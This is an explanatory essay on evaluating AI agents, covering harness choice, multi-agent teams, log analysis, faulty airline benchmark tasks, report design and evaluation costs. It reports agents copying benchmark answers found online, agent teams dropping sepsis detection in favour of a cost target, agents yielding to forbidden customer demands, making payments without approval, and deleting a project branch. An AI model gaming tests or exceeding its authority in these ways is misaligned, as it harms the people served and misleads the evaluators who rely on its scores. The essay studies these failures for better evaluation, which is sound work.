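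ShellBench's results have the same structure. Model averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. The standard deviation was about 15 points for model averages, 0.9 for harness averages, and 3.1 for the interaction between model and harness. Shares of variation depend on the squares of these numbers, so they understate the harness's importance. A typical model scored 6.2 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. Among the five highest-scoring models, that gap was 9.9 points, and the harness's share of the variation rose to 16.5%.

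The two sources also report different quantities. Epoch AI's figures are the largest differences it found for individual models, while Koc and colleagues' shares describe a whole set of models. The sources still disagree on one point, since Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, but the strongest models varied more in ShellBench. Very weak models may have passed too rarely for their results to vary much.

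The choice of harness matters more when models score close together. In ShellBench, no change of harness would lift GPT-6 Luna, at 18.8%, to the level of GPT-6 Astra. But switching from Pi to Claude Code turned Astra's 4.3-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 into a 7.6-point deficit. Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models. That is reasonable when the models are far apart, but a company choosing between Astra and Fable should test each in the harness it will use.

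Even the ranking of harnesses depends on the grading criteria. Many ShellBench tasks require the agent to name the files it used. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work without the criteria for naming sources and avoiding outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first.

### When the parts are agents

A developer may also build a system from several agents that have each passed their own tests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude model working alone with a team of nine copies of it. One copy managed the team and divided the work among eight programmers.

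In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

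With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the same team's result on the other task.

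Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer missed patients. When they did find the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

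That adjustment may overstate how much these behaviours explain the gap. A language model labelled the behaviours after being given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with making one agent responsible for the whole program and allowing it to change any part. The study covers only Claude models, and in its tasks a lower safety score is almost the same thing as a higher business score. It is therefore stronger evidence that teams choose differently from single agents than that teams are less competent.

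#### One agent for each user

In that study the agents shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents different users whose requests competed for a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and chose requests that current models could handle individually. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for teams whose agents could send each other messages:

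| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, patient's facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, patient's facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

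The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient with no appointment. In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

The coordinator has an advantage because it reads every request itself, but missing information was only part of the problem. When Opus 5's clinic team failed a patient whose facts arrived over several calls, the agent handling that patient already had every fact about the urgency in 57% of cases. Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With the shared budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5's agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

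When group bookings failed, the problem was often communication between agents. The user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of these episodes, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without changes. Giving a single leader sole control of checkout barely helped, at 47.4%.

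These results suggest that the booking assistant's developer could also have 16 copies, each acting for a different patient, compete for the same few appointments. The assistant's 200 separate errands can't replace this test.

### Finding the fault

Defenders of component tests can still argue that a failed task seldom shows what to repair. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, points out that one end-to-end run can take hours and yield very little information. It recommends testing each component alone and in combination with the others.

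Breaking a run into stages helps locate faults. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025), the best model, GPT-4o, had an end-to-end accuracy of 48.78%. Checking each stage separately showed that the main bottlenecks were proposing an action at the start and selecting one at the end. *SENTINEL* provides evidence that such detail leads to better repairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 was told exactly where it had broken a rule, its rate of safe success rose by 14.6 points. Feedback from a language-model judge, which missed nearly 83% of the unsafe attempts, raised the rate by 8.5 points.

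Both methods examine parts of a working agent. A developer can go further and replace one part, then measure the effect on the whole. Suppose the booking assistant received the exact text of every page instead of its encoder's reading. If its success rate rose from 65% to 80%, reading errors would account for failures on about 15% of errands. If the rate stayed at 65%, the encoder might still be faulty, because a later part could be failing on the same errands. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) recommends recording such a result as unresolved. In the decision-making system it audits, which has no language model, improving one part's score on its own metric did not detectably improve the decisions.

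Component tests are therefore most useful for diagnosis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly uses tests of separate abilities to explain failures and end-to-end tests to inform deployment decisions. If the success rate predicted from the booking assistant's component results is 86% but the whole agent achieves 65%, the developer should examine how the parts work together and whether the component tests resemble the situations the parts meet in use.

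## What a fuller evaluation report would contain, and what it costs

A gap between predicted and actual success rates doesn't identify the errands that failed, or the passes that did harm along the way. Researchers have proposed five main additions to the success rate:

| Proposal | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A profile of several measures | A weakness that an average hides, such as erratic results | Failures that none of the measures covers |
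| Joint pass criteria | Completed errands that broke a rule | How serious the violation was, or a rule nobody wrote down |
| Varied and hidden test sets | Memorised tasks, or dependence on one wording or layout | Harm on the way to a correct result |
| Reading trajectories | Shortcuts, faulty tasks and violations that nobody anticipated | Behaviour in situations that never arose during the test |
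| Trials in real use | Whether people accept the work, and problems that the simulator lacks | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Joint criteria, which require an attempt to get every part right, also lose information. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. Koc and colleagues report that 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only on naming the files, and they scored zero, the same as an attempt that recommended a restaurant that was closed that night.

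Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends using programs to generate new versions of a task by renaming fields, reordering responses and making tools fail. It also recommends repeating the test regularly, because an agent can get worse without anyone noticing.

### Three inferences that a score can't support alone

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as the record of everything an agent received, did and submitted, along with the grader's decision. The paper argues that people who rely on a benchmark score make three inferences, each of which needs checking against the logs.

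A benchmark score can misrepresent an agent's capability. Agents can inflate it by taking shortcuts, as when web-browsing agents found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Faulty tests can also make the score too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

They also infer that the capability will carry over to real use. In one study, code maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench tasks, often because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards. Tests can also understate what agents can do. In one set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving up to a budget of 50 million tokens, so they would have scored lower on a test with a small budget.

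Finally, they infer that a capable agent is safe to use. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A coding agent that fails because of a typing error scores zero, and so does one that deletes a whole branch of a project.

Kirgis and colleagues collected these examples from hundreds of logs and from reports by other evaluators. The examples show that such failures occur, but not how often.

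Their four principles turn an open question such as "did the agent cheat?" into a measurement:

1. Choose which inference to check. One confirmed case of a deleted database may be enough for a safety warning, but an explanation of why agents fail needs accurate counts.
2. Make sure the logs contain what the reader needs. Nobody can judge whether the booking assistant broke a rule without seeing the rules it received.
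3. Write a rubric for the behaviour, then compare its labels with people's labels on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If an agent cheats only in attempts that fail anyway, the cheating has not inflated its score. Claims about causes need an experiment.

### Half of the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, especially ones where the more capable agents did relatively worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the grader should have accepted the result. People checked every task afterwards.

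They found faults in 25 tasks. The answer key conflicted with the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was about half the corrected one, which the paper describes as "under-elicited by nearly 50%".

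These averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, since 20.8% is midway between 1.6% and 40.0%. Some of the rise comes from the method, because the search began with tasks that agents failed. But the team identified a specific fault in each faulty task, so much of the rise is probably real. Its size depends on who checks the tasks. Cuadron's team, which had examined the same tasks earlier, flagged 24, and the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50.

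The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some agents would probably fail catastrophically with real customers. Thirteen simulated tasks are weak evidence for that, but they are a good reason to test resistance to persuasion separately.

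### How people and models read the logs

Nobody can read thousands of long logs in full. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a sample that includes passes and failures, short and long runs, and extra examples of rare but serious situations. It also suggests looking at runs that hit a time or token limit, suspiciously quick successes, and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

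After that, a program or a language model can search the rest. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with cybersecurity tests on which models did unexpectedly badly. Some runs contained refusals, but a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few and missed those phrased differently. A language model given written definitions of four kinds of response did much better, and 99% of its labels were correct in a check of 400 samples.

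The airline tasks were harder to judge. GPT-5 flagged 35 as faulty, but people confirmed only 23 of them, so a developer who trusted GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and people confirmed 24. GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one, but people made their final decisions after the models had produced a first list, which may have made the models look more thorough than they were.

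Model readers also sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, report things that aren't in the log, or miss events in the middle of a long one. They may favour longer answers and outputs from models like themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long logs, making the model cite the relevant lines, and having people check both flagged and unflagged logs.

Even an accurate reader raises many false alarms about rare behaviour. Suppose the booking assistant misleads users about cancellation terms in 20 of 2,000 runs, and a reader catches 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It flags 19 real cases and 99 false ones. A person can check 118 logs in a few days, so the flags are still useful for finding incidents. But 118 is almost six times the true number of cases, so the flag count is a poor estimate of how often the assistant misleads users.

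Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut. The second is that only outcomes matter. They reply that a test has to predict future behaviour, and a lucky shortcut may not work again. The third is that using models to read the logs is expensive, and that these models have the same flaws as the agents. They reply that spotting one behaviour in a log is easier than completing the task, and that reading existing logs costs less than making new runs. This reply is convincing on cost, but the airline results show why people still have to check the models' findings.

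### A one-page report for the booking assistant

The developer tests the assistant on 100 errands, five times each, in four conditions. Three use the simulated clinic: one as normal, one with reworded requests, and one with tools that sometimes fail. The fourth uses 100 similar errands on a travel site that the assistant has never seen. All the results are invented.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Booking clinic appointments and paying deposits of up to $100, with approval before each payment; not for insurance claims |
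| Agent | Model and harness versions, tools, step limit and test dates |
| Training environments | One simulated clinic, with 2,000 errands; none appear in the test |
| Success at the clinic | 65% (95% range 56% to 74%) |
| With reworded requests | 61% |
| With failing tools | 57% |
| Held-out travel site | 38% |
| Errands passed in all five runs | 41% |
| Safe success at the clinic | 58%; another 7% of attempts passed but broke a rule |
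| Severity | 55 of 500 attempts broke a rule: 40 unnecessary notifications, 13 payments without approval, 2 payments to the wrong recipient |
| Grader error | Wrong on 4 of 100 passes and 10 of 100 failures checked by hand |
| Second harness | 59%, from 500 extra runs |
| Cost | $0.19 per run, before grading |
| Not tested | Harmful requests, planted instructions, other languages, real clinics |

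The range is wide because it is calculated with five runs of the same errand as one observation, a cautious choice. The grader's errors nearly cancel out, and correcting for them gives 0.65 × 0.96 + 0.35 × 0.10, or about 66%.

The two payments to the wrong recipient are the most important result on the page. They make up 0.4% of attempts, or about 40 per 10,000 errands, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 140. Princeton University recommends setting minimum standards for consistency and safety before deployment. An assistant with this record could fill in a payment form for the user to check, but shouldn't send money itself.

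### What 2,000 runs cost

One hundred tasks, five runs and four conditions make 2,000 runs for each pairing of model and harness. Koc and colleagues estimated the cost of ShellBench's everyday errands from token counts and November 2026 list prices:

| Model | Average cost per run | 2,000 runs, average | 2,000 runs, cheapest harness | 2,000 runs, dearest harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.19 | $380 | $200 (Pi) | $660 (OpenClaw) |
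| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.83 | $1,660 | $1,420 (Pi) | $1,860 (OpenClaw) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | $2,200 | $1,200 (Pi) | $3,880 (OpenClaw) |

Testing all three models in all five harnesses would take 30,000 runs and cost about $21,200.

Harder tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task on its index at maximum effort, so 2,000 such runs would cost $7,520. At the next lower effort setting, the model cost $2.72 per task and scored 65 instead of 66. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it had models try to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two thousand runs at that limit would cost $20 million, which makes this design too expensive for long research tasks.

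The table leaves out the cost of grading. If a person takes 10 minutes to check each of the 200 attempts in the grader audit and earns $60 an hour, the audit costs $2,000, five times the cost of all 2,000 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. Building the travel site would also cost extra.

Published costs can also be badly wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs of agents on a public leaderboard from their token records. One run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, because the published figure did not correctly account for the discount for text the model had already processed. A report should therefore give token counts and the date of the prices as well as the total cost.

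### What a small laboratory can drop

The first way to save money is to write fewer complete reports. A laboratory choosing between several agents can test each on a small budget, drop the lower-scoring half and repeat. In Srinivasan and Menzies' simulations on SWE-bench, this method picked an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best one 80% of the time, at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The simulations assumed that each task's cost was known in advance, and the standard for a successful pick was lenient. On 48 tasks, even a 14.6-point gap between a $34.16 run and a $170.78 run was not enough to distinguish them statistically. The method is good enough for a shortlist, and the laboratory can then write the full report for the winner only.

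Next, the laboratory could cut most of the repeats by running all 100 clinic errands once, repeating a random 40 of them four more times, and running the reworded and travel-site errands once each. These 460 runs would cost about $87 with GPT-6.1 Sol or $506 with GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error for the share of errands that pass all five times would grow from about 10 percentage points to 15.

This plan drops the condition with failing tools because the leading models in Princeton University's tests handled tool failures better than rewording. A laboratory with a small model should keep it, since failed tool calls did much more damage to the mostly small models in AgentRobustBench.

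Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks, but the best way to choose those tasks depends on the report's purpose. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44% to 70% of tasks and largely preserves the ranking of agents, but it predicts their scores much less well. It would be a poor choice for the booking assistant's report, where the scores themselves matter, and a random sample of errands would be safer. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) found that running a fifth of SWE-bench Verified's tasks cost $41 to $80, compared with about $225 for all of them, and that the choice of tasks affected which failures appeared.

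*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead stops a run once a small classifier predicts the result with high confidence. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. But the classifier is trained on logs from many earlier agents on the same benchmark, which a new in-house test won't have. And if the booking assistant pays at the end of an errand, stopping early could hide an unapproved payment.

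If the evaluation has to be cut down, the safety criteria, the hand check of the grader and the held-out site should be removed last, because leaving them out would bring back the problems the longer report was meant to solve.

### Objections to reporting more measures

More measures give developers more chances to pick a flattering one. If two agents are equally good and a developer compares them on 12 independent measures, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Choosing the measures and thresholds before the test, then publishing all the results, removes most of this freedom. RoboSeed, by Ma and colleagues, scores robot policies on capability, training cost, running cost, research value and reproducibility. It usefully prints a dash for any missing measurement and gives no total without it. As a result, the October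 2026 report has no overall ranking, which is honest but less helpful to readers who want one.

Totals also hide value judgements. Suppose one agent scores 80 for capability and 40 for affordability, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second leads 65 to 60. If capability counts for three quarters of the total, the first leads 70 to 62.5. Ma and colleagues describe their weights as a decision policy and offer other weights for different budgets. A joint pass mark also depends on a value judgement. When Koc and colleagues stopped requiring agents to name their sources and avoid outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7% on the same work. Publishing the results separately lets users apply their own priorities, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisations deploying an agent know best which failures matter.

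A further objection is that developers can train for any published measure. *BYOB* describes a cycle in which researchers invent a benchmark, developers optimise for it until scores bunch near the top, and a harder version replaces it. A longer report doesn't end this cycle, but it is harder to do well on many measures by exploiting one weakness. Hidden tasks offer more protection, but outsiders can't check them for faults. Koc and colleagues have marked 20 of ShellBench's 100 tasks for public release, so readers will be able to inspect those.

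Realistic tests are also harder to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues note that over half the tasks in one web benchmark changed in some way within a year. If the booking assistant's score on real clinic sites falls from 60% to 50%, the agent or the sites may have changed. A developer can use a fixed simulator to compare training methods and run a smaller trial on real sites before release.

### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

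Developers' reports already go beyond success rates, but unevenly. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score and the time per task, although it estimated the times by simulating the model's speed. It used other tasks to test whether the model overstepped its authority, so readers can't work out how often the model completed a task without doing so. Muse Glimmer's scorecard consists mostly of single numbers, and the Nemotron report doesn't quantify its regressions. Kirgis and colleagues complain that the public generally has to trust the results in model releases without seeing the logs. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs.

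Independent evaluators fill some of the gaps. Artificial Analysis compares models by score and cost per task, which helps buyers but doesn't show whether an agent would pass the same task twice. ShellBench comes closest to the one-page report, with joint safety criteria, repeated attempts, five harnesses, costs and a human check of individual grading decisions. It doesn't measure severity, and no one independently graded whole submissions. Princeton's reliability tests cover rewording, tool failures and severity, but use only one harness per benchmark.

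Outside evaluators can't fill in the row on training environments, because only the developer knows what the agent trained on.
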